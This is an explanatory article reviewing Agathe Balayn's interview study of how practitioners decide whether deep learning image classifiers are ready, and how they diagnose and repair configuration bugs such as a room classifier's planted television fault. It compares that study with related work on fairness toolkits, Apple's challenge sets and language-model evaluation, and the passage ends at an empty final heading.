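# Agathe Balayn's studies of how practitioners handle failures in deep learning vision models

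## The question, the concepts and the 2023 interview study

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom". Most current image classifiers are deep learning models, which are large networks of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through many labelled example pictures. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a model tells a kitchen from a bedroom, so the people who build it cannot check those rules by reading them and have to judge from its behaviour whether it is fit for release.

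Agathe Balayn and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have studied how practitioners handle failures in deep learning vision models. Their main study, *Faulty or Ready?*, is based on interviews with 18 data scientists, data engineers and software engineers who build machine learning models at work. It examines which failures practitioners try to rule out before they deploy a model, and how they do so. Balayn wrote the paper with Natasa Rikalo, Jie Yang and Alessandro Bozzon, all then at Delft, and they published it in April 2023 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

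Balayn defended her doctoral thesis, *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, at Delft in October 2023. The interview study is one of its chapters. She then became a postdoctoral researcher in New York, according to her Microsoft Research staff profile, *Agathe Balayn*. In September 2026 she moved to the research centre RC Trust, where she studies how organisations produce, evaluate and govern AI systems, as Wilking reported in *studying ai in practice* (2026).

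Wrongly deciding to release a model can cause unforeseen harm. Balayn and colleagues cite classifiers that separate benign from malignant moles. The classifiers performed well in development but proved inaccurate on dark skin because the data behind them was biased. In the thesis, Balayn traces such harm to practitioners' choices that introduce errors into the data or the model. These errors produce wrong outputs, which create a risk of harm. In one example, a developer of a system that allocates welfare benefits deletes all records with missing values. This removes most of one part of the population from the training data, so the system makes more mistakes about those people.

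By 2023 researchers had published many tools meant to break this chain early. Some generate test inputs that are likely to make a model fail. UMLAUT warns developers about unsuitable training settings, and Amazon's SageMaker Debugger monitors training for known signs of trouble. Explainability methods are meant to show what a model's predictions depend on. Most of the tools aimed at higher accuracy, but it was unknown whether practitioners shared that aim or used any of the tools. Balayn and colleagues looked for studies of how people handle this kind of failure in vision models and found none. The closest work dealt with programs that crash, or with end users who train their own models.

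The gap was real but narrow, and others were studying related questions. *Zeno* (2023), published two months before the conference, opens with hour-long interviews with 18 practitioners about evaluating machine learning models in general. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023), published in March, includes 12 interviews about re-engineering vision models. Two years later, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) returned to testing, debugging and repair, but was not limited to images. The Delft group added a single case, with faults deliberately built into it, that they gave to every participant.

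### Failures, bugs and the measures of a classifier

The study takes the terms "failure" and "bug" from software engineering. A failure is model behaviour that does not meet the model's requirements. A bug is the cause of a failure, and therefore what needs to be corrected. For example, if a model labels some living rooms as bedrooms, that is a failure. The bug may be that the training pictures included too few living rooms with the kind of sofa found in the mislabelled ones.

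Balayn and colleagues study configuration bugs, where the code does what its developer intended but what the developer intended was wrong. The developer may have chosen an unsuitable architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's layers), collected a biased or undersized set of pictures, or picked poor training settings. A model with such a bug runs without crashing and labels every picture, often correctly. The researchers exclude bugs in the program code, such as those that stop the script with an error message or convert the images into the wrong format on the way to the model.

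The definition of failure also depends on requirements that are seldom complete. No classifier is correct on every picture, so someone has to choose a measure, a threshold and a set of pictures to measure on before anyone can say that a model is failing. The research literature offers many measures but, as Balayn and colleagues point out, little help in choosing among them.

The usual measures are easiest to follow on an example, and the study's own example, a model that recognises five kinds of room, will do. Its developers split their labelled photographs in two. The model learns from the training data, and the developers hold back the test data to see how it does on pictures it has not met. Suppose the test data consists of 500 photographs, 100 of each room, with these (invented) results:

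| True room | Predicted bathroom | Predicted bedroom | Predicted dining room | Predicted kitchen | Predicted living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 96 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Dining room | 0 | 0 | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 20 | 76 | 2 |
| Living room | 0 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 76 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 400, which gives an accuracy of 80 percent. The matrix also shows which rooms the model confuses, which the accuracy figure does not. The model mixes up dining rooms with kitchens, and bedrooms with living rooms. Precision and recall describe one class at a time. The model labelled 104 pictures as kitchens and 76 of them were kitchens, so its precision is 73 percent. It found 76 of the 100 real kitchens, so its recall is 76 percent. Precision matters to someone who relies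 on the announcement "kitchen", while recall matters to someone who is standing in a kitchen and needs to be told so.

Testing can reveal overfitting but may not reveal distribution shift. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones, which makes its accuracy lower in the test than in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A test does not reveal this difference when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, because both then differ from real use in the same way.

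A model can also give the right answer for a poor reason. The visual elements it relies on are called its features, and ovens are a better feature for recognising kitchens than wall tiles. One way to look for features is with a saliency map, an overlay on a single picture that marks the pixels estimated to have most influenced the prediction. The person reading the map must still decide what in the marked region mattered, which could be the oven, its colour or the shine on its door.

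### The room classifier and its planted faults

Each participant received the same written scenario. A company wants to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. An intern has built a model that sorts pictures into bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen and living room. He collected the pictures through Google's search engine and added altered copies by flipping, cropping and changing the brightness. His model is a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and he trained it further on the room pictures. The internship has ended, and the participant takes over. The participant has to say whether the model can go into use or needs improvement and, if it does, which issues to address and how.

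Participants started with the model's test accuracy, its confusion matrix and sample pictures labelled with the true and predicted rooms. One participant, thinking aloud, gave the accuracy as 80 percent. The paper reproduces twelve of the pictures, three for each room except the bathroom, and the model gets one in each group of three wrong. The researchers deliberately kept the task vague to see what practitioners choose to do when asked whether a model is ready.

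The researchers had chosen the pictures to simulate two kinds of failure. Explicit failures show up as wrong answers on the test data. For example, the living rooms that the model misclassified as bedrooms all contained a sofa that looks like a bed. Implicit failures don't show up in the test results, and the researchers included several. Every living room in the training data had a television, and no other room did. A model trained on such pictures can score well by detecting televisions, as long as the test data has the same pattern, but it may misclassify a bedroom that has a television. Cats appeared in all the pictures of certain rooms, which could have the same effect. A subtler hint was that the only kitchen the model misclassified was also the only one with stools, which suggests that stools influenced the prediction more than the oven did.

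The largest planted fault affected the whole collection of pictures. A web search for rooms returns professional, high-resolution photographs of fancy interiors, whereas the system's users would photograph plainer rooms with simple cameras. Participants never saw an example of the users' photographs. The interviewers stressed that the intern's pictures came from the web and that users would take their own, everyday ones, then waited to see who noticed the mismatch. The scenario therefore allowed for both reactive debugging, which is work on a failure already seen, and proactive debugging, which is the search for failures that have not yet appeared.

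### Participants, interviews and coding

The group recruited unpaid participants through its own network, searches on professional social networks, and suggestions from other participants. The 18 people, 13 men and 5 women, came from 17 companies and public organisations, including hospitals. All had at least three years of experience there and had worked on classification, though not always of images. Their fields included diagnosis from X-rays, surveillance of airport luggage, banking, and fraud detection in text. Four had little experience with computer vision, having built a vision model only a few times. Seven had mid-level experience, with less than four years of developing models, and seven had more than that. The researchers wanted this spread because they expected experience to affect how people handle failures.

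The researchers settled the wording of the scenario and the questions in two pilot sessions. The interviews took about an hour each. After discussing their background, participants read the scenario and described aloud what they would do, why, and how they would decide that the model was ready. A blank template of circles and arrows helped them lay out their steps. The interviewers waited until towards the end to ask about steps that a participant had left out and to show slides with examples of explanations. These included saliency maps and the output of SECA, a method Balayn had published with other colleagues in 2021 that produces rules in words, such as one linking an oven to the prediction "kitchen". Remarks made before these prompts are therefore better evidence of habit than remarks made after them.

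For the analysis, the researchers had drawn up eight working assumptions from the literature, including that practitioners follow the steps of ordinary software debugging and that they use tools from research. Balayn and colleagues write that the literature "seems to implicitly make" these assumptions, so a result that contradicts one of them contradicts the group's reading of the field, not necessarily a claim that any researcher had made. The two interviewers each coded the first ten interviews on their own, attaching short labels to what the participants had said. They then reconciled their labels and went through all 18 interviews again, ending with 197 codes in 30 groups and 14 themes. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed before reconciling, or give a rule for when to stop recruiting, whereas the interviewers for *Zeno* stopped once the last few conversations had produced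 no new themes.

### How far the design can carry conclusions

Balayn and colleagues discuss most of the design's limits and do not think these affect the validity of the results. All participants reasoned about the same simple case, which may have hidden what is particular to their own work. The authors reply that giving each person a different case would have prevented a fair comparison and raised confidentiality problems. They add that participants drew readily on their own projects, and that one called the scenario "very realistic". Participants also had no code to inspect, but none asked for it, and the authors note that a session with code would have taken longer.

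The absence of commercial pressure is harder to assess. Balayn and her colleagues thought it put participants in a more ideal position to describe their process. This is partly plausible, since a person who misses the problem with the web photographs when no client is waiting will probably not do better under a deadline. But at work the same person could open the whole dataset, try the model on a few pictures from a phone, or ask a colleague, none of which was possible in an hour's conversation about sample pictures. Omissions in the interview are therefore weak evidence of omissions on the job. The group's 2022 experiment provides slightly better evidence because practitioners had a working debugging tool, although it too used a prepared case.

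The sample is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. People recruited through networks tend to resemble one another, and some may have given an unpaid hour because the topic interested them. The 18 participants came from 17 organisations, so the study is unlikely to describe the habits of a single employer. The authors concede that interviews can never guarantee a complete list of practices. They limit their findings to the development of image models before release, but expect some to hold elsewhere because practitioners tend to have had the same training.

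Each quotation in the paper is labelled with a participant's number and level of vision experience. These labels conflict for seven of the 18 participants, which the paper doesn't mention. P4, P8, P9 and P10 are labelled low in some places and high in others, P5 and P11 low or mid, and P13 mid or high. Eleven people are labelled high at least once, although the sample is supposed to contain only seven with high experience. The thesis chapter repeats conflicting labels. Some of the conflicts may come from a wrong participant number next to a correct experience level, and the analysis may have used the right groups throughout, but a reader can't tell. The conflicts don't affect counts over all 18 participants, but comparisons between beginners and experts depend on the labels. Because the low group has only four people, one or two misplaced participants could change the results of those comparisons.

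## What counts as a failure, and when a model is called ready

### The failures that participants raised

Wrong answers came first for the participants in the 2023 interview study. Most of them looked for the errors that the room classifier made most often. Two experienced participants started with the rarest errors instead. They expected these to show what makes the task hard, and thought that solving them might take care of the common errors too. Other kinds of failure that researchers write about came up less evenly, as Balayn and colleagues found:

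| Kind of failure | Example for the room classifier | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the test data | A dining room labelled as a kitchen | Main focus (no count) |
| Feature failure | A kitchen recognised by its wall tiles instead of its oven | 17 of 18 |
| Unknown unknowns | A bedroom labelled as a living room with high confidence | 6 of 18 |
| Natural distribution shift | Dim phone pictures, after training on bright professional ones | 2 of 18 |
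| Unfairness | More errors on kitchens from regions missing from the training data | A few (no count) |

Two participants worried about distribution shift. One wanted to test the model on another set of pictures because the intern's were all very bright, whereas users might take theirs with a phone on a cloudy day. The other suspected that the training pictures came from catalogues and did not expect the model to work well in people's houses. The authors describe both participants as highly experienced, but they are P4 and P9, who are among those with conflicting experience labels, so the result doesn't show that only experts think of distribution shift. Several other participants dismissed the problem because they would try to collect "representative" training data anyway.

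On unfairness, one participant remarked that what people call a kitchen or a dining room depends on the person and the culture. Another thought unfairness was irrelevant to this model. Balayn and colleagues question the second view, since rooms may look different in different parts of the world.

The figure of 17 for feature failures is not comparable with the others. It covers everyone who discussed the issue, including people who gave it low priority or dismissed it. Some may have raised it only after the interviewers showed them examples of explanations, and the paper doesn't separate those remarks from the spontaneous ones.

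Participants who did look for feature failures checked whether the model seemed to have learned nothing relevant, or whether it labeled a kitchen correctly without using the fridge or the oven, which a person would have looked at. One participant would check the model's correct answers only after understanding the wrong ones. Another stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Some participants didn't know, or had forgotten, that a model can reach the right answer through questionable features.

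According to Balayn and colleagues, research on testing machine learning models does not cover feature failures, possibly because there are no metrics for them. They consider Shared Interest a first step. This method sorts pictures by whether the model's answer is correct, which is all that accuracy measures, and by whether the model's features match what people expect.

### Reactive and proactive debugging

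To debug reactively, participants picked an area of poor performance in the confusion matrix and looked at the corresponding images. Proactive debugging starts without a visible error. Some participants inspected the model's features for anything implausible. To find a distribution shift, they compared the training images with the images they imagined users would take, or proposed searching for more varied images. They often found hidden failures by chance while investigating a wrong answer.

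Participants with little experience of computer vision spent much of their time trying to understand the model in general before turning to particular errors. They were unfamiliar with the idea of proactive debugging, which means searching for failures that have not yet appeared. Those with mid-level experience concentrated on visible errors, while the most experienced discussed all kinds of goals. But 75 percent of the mid- and high-experience participants discussed proactive debugging only when the interviewers prompted them.

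The paper gives no count behind the 75 percent. The two groups had 14 members in total. Ten people would be 71 percent and eleven would be 79 percent, so the authors either rounded loosely or calculated the share from a different number of people.

Balayn and colleagues find the result concerning because the scenario strongly implied a distribution shift. The result suggests that these participants knew about proactive debugging but did not turn to it first. It is weaker evidence that they would have released the model without it. The materials participants received at the start made visible errors a natural place to begin, so someone who treats features as a second step may not have reached that step before the interviewer asked.

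### How a model can pass its test and fail in use

The planted television fault shows why the order matters. Suppose a model answers "living room" whenever a picture contains a television, and recognises the other four rooms by sensible features. It is tested on 500 web photographs, 100 of each room (these numbers are invented). Every living room has a television and no other room does, so the model labels all 500 correctly.

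The company then collects 500 photographs from users' homes, again 100 of each room. Thirty of the living rooms have no television and 20 of the bedrooms do. The model gets these 50 pictures wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent overall and to 70 percent on living rooms. It fails every time a blind user who doesn't own a television is in the living room. Testing on another 5,000 web photographs with the same pattern would have given another perfect score.

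The study's criticism of how practitioners judge reliability can be put as an argument with two premises:

1. Scores on test data drawn from the same source as the training data cannot reveal a distribution shift.
2. Practitioners judge whether a model is ready mainly by its results on such data.

It follows that a model can pass its test and still fail in use.

The example establishes the first premise, but only for the scores. A person who looks through the pictures may well notice that they all show expensive interiors. The second premise depends on what 18 people said about a hypothetical case, and some of them did propose collecting other data. The conclusion is only that such failures are possible. The study did not follow any models into use, so its results don't show how often these failures happen.

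A few participants objected that odd features do no harm as long as the answers are right. They would first test the model on new pictures that represent its actual use. They would suspect its features only if it made more errors there, and would otherwise accept features that make no sense to a person. This procedure works in the television example because the photographs from users' homes expose the fault.

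Balayn and colleagues reply that the approach depends on what the use requires and on whether anyone can obtain representative data, which contracts or privacy may prevent. The point about data is strong here, since the pictures would have to come from inside blind people's homes. Even with a representative sample, the average can hide a serious problem, as the 90 percent does for users without a television.

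One participant said that a model should not pick up on pacemakers. If patients with pacemakers do have a certain disease more often, a model that relies on the pacemaker could stay accurate on representative data but would be useless to a doctor who needs to know whether the image shows signs of the disease. When a use requires sound features, relying on the wrong ones is a failure even if accuracy holds. The participants' objection still holds for other uses.

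### The satisfaction point

The interviewers also asked participants how they would decide that the model was ready. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of products built on language models, makes a distinction that helps to sort the answers. It separates the quality people want to judge, how they measure it, and the level they count as good enough. Participants in the 2023 study mostly judged correctness and measured it by accuracy, precision or recall, but they differed widely on what level was good enough.

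Some practitioners decided by intuition how accurate a model had to be, and one of them wanted as much accuracy as possible. Another asked for more than 95 percent because the users were blind and safety came first. A third didn't know how hard the task was, so could not say what accuracy would be acceptable without an existing model for comparison. A fourth would have asked how often people agree about the same pictures, and would not have expected the model to do better than that. Others let the client set the threshold.

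How strict the 95 percent threshold is depends on the test data. The television model would pass with 100 percent on web photographs but fail with 90 percent in users' homes. The percentage also doesn't show how often users will encounter errors. Someone who consults a model with 95 percent accuracy ten times a day will get a wrong answer every other day on average.

Some participants accepted more errors on one room in return for fewer on another. Two thirds of this group recognised that different uses call for different metrics. One suggested that recall matters less than precision for autonomous cars, which is debatable, since failing to detect a pedestrian is a recall error.

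The more experienced participants treated metrics as a first indication, then looked at individual pictures and excused many of the errors. They accepted errors on pictures with a doubtful label and errors that a person might also make. One participant would accept a mistake on a very unusual bathroom, and would also tolerate a wrong answer if the model's confidence was low, for example 60 percent for "dining room" and 39 percent for "kitchen". Balayn and colleagues consider most of these excuses questionable when the stakes are high. The comparison with human error is particularly weak here because a sighted person who mistakes a photograph of a kitchen for a dining room can look again, while a blind user may have no easy way to check the answer.

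No participant gave a precise way to judge how severe a failure is, or when a trade-off between failures is acceptable. Balayn and colleagues suggest developing metrics or frameworks that record the severity of different errors. A simple version multiplies the number of errors of each type by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model labels 20 kitchens as dining rooms and 25 dining rooms as kitchens, and that overlooking a kitchen is ten times as serious because of the hot stove. The total is 20 × 10 + 25 × 1 = 225. A model that made 5 errors of the more serious type and 40 of the other would have the same accuracy but a total of only 90. Someone still has to set the weights, and the user is better placed to do so than the developer.

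### Who decides which errors are acceptable

Many participants did not think this decision was theirs. They said the client or the model's owner had the final say, and they wanted experts in the field to say which mistakes were tolerable. One participant would have shown ambiguous pictures to people as close as possible to the end users and asked whether they saw a bedroom or a living room. But experts were often hard to reach, which was one of the developers' main problems.

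Deciding whether a model is ready is still difficult when clients make the decision, because they depend on developers for much of what they know about the model. Participants described having to convince clients and users that a model was sound. If a developer tests a model only on web photographs and reports 95 percent accuracy, the client may approve it without knowing that nobody has tested it on users' pictures. Balayn and colleagues likewise worry that others in the organisation may be unaware of the failures that practitioners overlook.

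Employers also influence how far practitioners look. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues studied 30 developers who worked on two prepared cases with medical data, one of which involved predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Fairness toolkits are code libraries that measure how a model treats different groups and help reduce the differences.

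Twelve of the 30 participants applied all the metrics available in the toolkits without asking what they meant, and called the model satisfactory once the metrics reached certain values. Six of the ten developers who were new to fairness did this, but only two of the eleven most experienced did. When the interviewers asked about the limits of fairness methods, only 20 percent of the participants mentioned distribution shift.

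Some developers said they had no dedicated time to investigate harm, and their organisations often set no requirements about it. Responsibility was frequently unclear. A developer could point out a problem, but the client made the final decision on deployment. Two participants said the decision to build a system depended mainly on how much time and money it would save. Another recalled telling a manager in an interview that a company should recommend music worth listening to. The manager dismissed this as idealistic and said the company was all about revenue.

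Balayn argues from these studies that machine learning continues to cause harm, despite so much research on preventing it, because researchers have concentrated on technical methods and paid too little attention to what developers do with them. Developers may not know a method, may find it unusable, or may work for an organisation that gives them no reason to use it. Balayn therefore thinks that better tools are not enough and that education, organisations and regulation also have to change.

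The interviews support the part of this argument about practice. They show developers overlooking known problems and using metrics uncritically, and give plausible reasons for both. The link from these habits to actual harm is an inference, since both studies used prepared cases and nobody was affected by the results. The samples also limit how far the findings generalize, because only about one in twelve of the people Balayn approached agreed to take part, and employees of Dutch start-ups were overrepresented.

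*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) adds evidence from two public-sector projects where deployment decisions depended on issues that standard model evaluation would not have settled. In one project, these issues included whether the necessary data was available and whether the model's outputs could feed into a governed referral process. A model may therefore do well in every test and still not be ready for deployment, because the institution is not ready to use it.

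### Later studies of evaluation practice

In 30 interviews about the harms of machine learning, Balayn and Gadiraju (*Harmful Impacts of ML*, 2025) also found that developers worked informally, with no standard across their concerns and practices. The number of interviews and the description of the participants match those of the fairness toolkit study, so both papers may draw on the same interviews and may not be independent evidence.

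The other studies deal with language models. A photograph of a room usually has one correct label, but a summary or a chatbot's reply can be good in many ways. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on other companies' models. Their methods ranged from "vibe checks", in which people try a system and form an impression, to more organised evaluation.

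The researchers defend such informal judgement as a necessary adaptation to language models. Balayn and colleagues are more critical of informal practice, but the two positions are compatible. Personal judgement is hard to avoid when no answer is uniquely correct, but that doesn't justify testing a room classifier only on web photographs, since anyone with access to users' pictures can label them and count the errors.

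The practitioners in the 2025 interviews also had trouble using the results they collected. They could see that a product was failing, but not whether the cause was the instructions to the model, the document retrieval system, or the model itself. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. The main problem in the 2023 study came at an earlier stage, where many participants did not look for the failure.

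Van der Maden and colleagues cite a larger study at Microsoft, in which Nahar and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6 percent of their evaluation effort on manual testing. Only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5 percent reported choosing metrics ad hoc. These figures come from one company and concern language models, so they don't measure how common the habits of the 18 vision practitioners are. However, they are evidence that ad hoc evaluation also occurs in a company with far more resources than a start-up.

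### Guidance without a standard procedure

Balayn and colleagues call the process of making a model ready "subjective and not standardized", and say the point at which practitioners are satisfied with a model is ambiguous. But they do not want to standardise the process, because it depends too much on the model's use, the people involved and the organisation. They ask instead for guidance that leaves room for different ways of working, such as suggested steps, examples of pitfalls and a shared library of practices. Balayn later argued more firmly that standardising practice is impossible, and therefore undesirable, given the variety of applications and harms.

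The fairness interviews partly support this caution, since developers can treat even a well-meant tool as a box to tick. But instead of setting a fixed procedure, a standard could require developers to state where their test pictures came from and whether intended users took any of them, and leave the rest of the process open. Such a rule would have exposed the largest fault in the room scenario without telling anyone how to repair the model. Balayn has since begun to study how AI standards are made, as Wilking reported, focusing on how the people who write them understand and govern AI supply chains.

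## How practitioners look for the cause and repair the model

In ordinary software debugging, a programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, tests it, and then corrects the program or revises the hypothesis. Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice. The programmer suspects that double-clicking the payment button sends the order twice, adds a line of code that records every click, and places a trial order. If the record confirms the suspicion, the programmer changes the button.

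Participants in the 2023 interview study also worked by trial and error, but most skipped the two middle steps and went straight from an idea of the cause to a correction. When they suspected the model's design or training settings, they often tried alternatives without a specific hypothesis.

### Where the bug can be

From the interviews, Balayn and colleagues derived five categories of bug. The examples here are invented, except for the planted television fault:

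| Category | What is wrong | Example for the room classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The architecture of the network | Too few layers to tell similar rooms apart |
| Data-statistics | The number of pictures in each class | 2,000 bedrooms but only 200 kitchens |
| Data-content | What the pictures show | A television in every living room and nowhere else |
| Data-engineering | How developers scale, filter, alter or label the pictures | Pictures shrunk until an oven is a grey smudge |
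| Training-parameter | The settings of the training procedure | Steps so large that training never settles |

The authors knew of no machine learning research on data-engineering bugs, although finding such a bug early can save a round of retraining. They suggest that this work falls to data management researchers, who have too little contact with machine learning.

### Two routes from the same error

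Experienced participants began with the architecture and the number of pictures per class, then moved on to data engineering and training settings. They would have looked last at the sample picture of a kitchen that the model had labelled as a dining room. One described trying different architectures as something "I do dumbly at the beginning".

On this route, the practitioner trains several versions of the model and watches the training curves, which plot the model's error during training. If the error keeps falling on the training pictures but rises on others, the model is overfitting, and the practitioner constrains it or adds altered copies of the pictures. The practitioner can also change the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, so that the model learns to separate kitchens from dining rooms more clearly. The practitioner keeps the best version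 and studies individual pictures only if the error persists.

Less experienced participants looked for the cause in the data, which they understood better than the network. They would compare images of kitchens that the model had labelled as dining rooms with correctly labelled ones, and look for something that only the errors had in common, such as stools. They would then add more images of kitchens with stools and retrain the model. Some assumed that better data could solve every problem, although a network large enough for the old dataset may be too small for a larger and more varied one, and will then perform worse on it.

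The experts had practical reasons for examining the images last. One argued that studying them is pointless while the training is poor, and that anyone can guess without looking that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. In this scenario, however, the planted faults were mainly in what the images showed, so the experts would have reached them last. The contrast between the groups is also uncertain, because P8, who called looking at the images "the last step", is one of the participants with conflicting experience labels.

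### Five kinds of hypothesis about the data

Participants who examined pictures or saliency maps came up with five kinds of hypothesis. For the mislabelled kitchen, they would look like this:

| Hypothesis | Applied to the mislabelled kitchen |
|---|---|
| The model uses irrelevant features | It treats stools as a sign of a dining room |
| The model has learned too few features | It recognises ovens but not sinks or fridges |
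| The model gives features the wrong weight | It notices the oven, but the stools count for more |
| The data has a blind spot that produces unknown unknowns | Open-plan kitchens are missing, and the model confidently mislabels all of them |
| The picture itself lacks something expected or contains something misleading | The hob is outside the frame |

Beginners did not propose irrelevant features, because they either didn't think features could be wrong or didn't know how to identify the wrong ones. Participants described features at different levels of detail. One suspected that a bed had confused the model because its style was "not classic", while others pointed to parts, textures or colours.

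Several of these hypotheses can fit the same picture, and they require different repairs. If stools mislead the model, adding training images of kitchens with stools should help. If the hob is outside the frame, asking the user for a second photograph may fix the problem.

### Testing a hypothesis

Most participants tested a hypothesis about the cause of a failure by making the corresponding correction, retraining the model and checking whether it improved. Balayn and colleagues call this "correction as instrumentation". Participants often looked at training curves or data statistics first, in case these ruled the hypothesis out.

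A better score after a repair is weak evidence that the practitioner found the cause. Suppose a practitioner adds 300 kitchens with stools to the training data, and recall for kitchens rises from 76 to 82 percent. The stools may have caused the gain, but so may having 300 more kitchens of any kind, or chance differences between the two training runs. To tell whether the stools mattered, the practitioner would have to train another model with 300 extra kitchens that have no stools. Someone who only wants a higher score can skip this step. But if the diagnosis was wrong, the original fault is still there and may reappear on pictures that the test data doesn't represent.

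Retraining is also expensive. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* describes a student team that rebuilt seven vision models for about $105,000, including $60,000 to rent processors. One shortcut its interviewees used was to compare scores after a quarter of the training. The study also analysed 348 defects from 27 open-source projects. Of the 90 defects in the training stage, 72 percent caused no crash, and the most frequent symptom was lower accuracy than expected. The defects include errors in program code, which the Delft group left out, but the findings confirm that developers often have to search for a cause without an error message.

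Only three participants in the 2023 study tested hypotheses directly. They would check the model's answer on pictures that contained only the suspected feature, or everything except it, which they either found or made by altering existing pictures. One participant suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white. He would cover everything that wasn't white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. If it did, he would collect pictures of kitchens in other colours.

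A practitioner can test the stool hypothesis without retraining the model by covering the stools and running the model again. If the answer changes to "kitchen", the stools probably mattered. The patch used to cover them could itself have changed the answer, so it helps to repeat the test on several pictures and to cover other objects for comparison. The participants who worked this way found it difficult and wanted more support.

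Practitioners at Apple described a more systematic way of testing. For *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 of them, eight of whom worked mainly on images or gesture recognition. When these practitioners suspected a failure, they collected similar examples, which the researchers call a challenge set, and checked whether the model failed on them consistently.

One Apple practitioner showed an app to other people and discovered that its model put pictures containing hands into one class, often wrongly. The standard test had missed this because hands were correlated with that class in both the training and test data, just as televisions were with living rooms in the Delft scenario. Building a challenge set can be hard when nobody has recorded the relevant property. In another case, the length of a person's beard seemed to matter, but the dataset recorded only whether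 there was a beard.

The Apple interviews cast doubt on how far the Delft result applies to daily work. Apple's practitioners described their own products, for which they had user tests and usage data. The two groups also tested different things. A challenge set shows that a failure is systematic but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, Apple's practitioners usually compared the challenge set with the training data.

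### Repairs and their risks

The participants in the 2023 study proposed four types of repair. The simplest was to change the data. Those who didn't want to study the images would add mirrored, rotated or recoloured copies of them. This can reduce overfitting, but copies of catalogue photographs don't add any other kind of photograph to the data.

Others would add or remove pictures with a particular feature, or hide the feature. One suggested detecting the cats and masking them if they appeared only in dining rooms. But if the masks then appear only in dining rooms, the model can learn to recognise the masks instead. Another participant would deliberately label some dining rooms as kitchens to balance the numbers, which risks teaching the model the error it already makes.

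Experienced participants also changed the training settings. They would penalise errors in the weakest classes more heavily, or give more weight to pictures the model had got wrong. If some of those pictures have wrong labels, the model learns the labelling mistakes more thoroughly.

The experts mainly repaired models by changing the architecture. One considered this more expensive than collecting data, since it takes a specialist's time while crowd workers can gather ordinary pictures cheaply. In medical imaging, where each scan comes from a patient, changing the architecture may be the only option.

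Some beginners would leave the model unchanged and build something around it. They proposed a separate model for the two rooms it confused most, extra classes for very varied rooms, or hand-written rules. One such rule would change a weak "dining room" prediction to "kitchen" if the picture showed metal and black glass together, as on an oven. It would also mislabel a dining room with an oven visible through the doorway. A more experienced participant would pass difficult pictures to human workers. Balayn and colleagues note that these solutions do not appear in the research literature, but consider them useful in practice.

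Practitioners needed information from other people to choose among these repairs. They wanted to ask earlier developers how they had processed the images and which experiments they had run, and to ask domain experts which features a sound model should use. Domain experts can also recognise irrelevant features that a developer can't, for example in an X-ray.

### Why practitioners do not use the published tools

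Participants used almost none of the debugging tools that researchers had published. They mentioned saliency maps, and one mentioned a method for grouping similar images, but the only debugging tool anyone named was TensorBoard, a common program for displaying training curves. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness, since some practitioners don't have the knowledge or time to search for research tools. They recommend that researchers publicise their work more.

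The researchers' own results suggest that publicizing explanation methods would not be enough to get practitioners to use them. When the interviewers showed the more experienced participants an unfamiliar type of explanation, only half could imagine using it. Beginners could not see how to use any of the explanations. These were first reactions, so they don't show what people would do after some practice.

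Elsewhere, the paper gives a different reason for the missing hypothesis tests, a lack of efficient methods. If that is right, the remedy is to build better tools before publicising them.

Other interviews point to obstacles besides a lack of awareness of tools. The four academic researchers interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* knew several tools and used some of them. One complained of jargon and unclear tutorials, and another preferred to have ChatGPT write the code for an investigation. They were sceptical of a single tool for testing, debugging and repair, because it would have to make too many assumptions about their work. The developers interviewed for *iNNspector* (2024) blamed a lack of guidelines, best practices and suitable tools. Only one of them ever debugged models systematically, and did so "occasionally".

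### The proposed remedies

The Delft group turned the interviews into a question bank, a list of what practitioners may need to ask about a model. It covers the data, performance, expectations, architecture, training, features and successive versions of the model. Two of the questions are whether the test data covers every situation the model may meet in use, and whether to work on the data or on the training settings. The group marks both as questions that researchers have not studied extensively. The bank combines questions from all 18 participants, so it could help a beginner who might not think to ask where the test pictures came from.

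A companion diagram, which the authors call a framework, arranges the participants' goals, steps and sources of information into a workflow and shows who can contribute at each stage. The authors propose it as a starting point for a shared library of practices. They did not test the question bank or the framework in the study, so it is unknown whether people who use them find more bugs.

Balayn and her co-authors also want developers to keep records of intermediate models, including which experiments they ran and why. The participants often documented little beyond version numbers. Fuller records would have helped in the room scenario, where the intern had left and participants had to guess how he had prepared the pictures.

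None of the participants had learned a process for handling failures in a degree program. They had picked it up from colleagues, blog posts and their own projects. Balayn and colleagues recommend teaching it through exercises with worked examples. One researcher in the 2025 interviews complained that tutorials explain how to build a model but not what may go wrong. Tutorials also tend to use clean data, which hides the problems learners most need to practice handling.

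### What newer tools change

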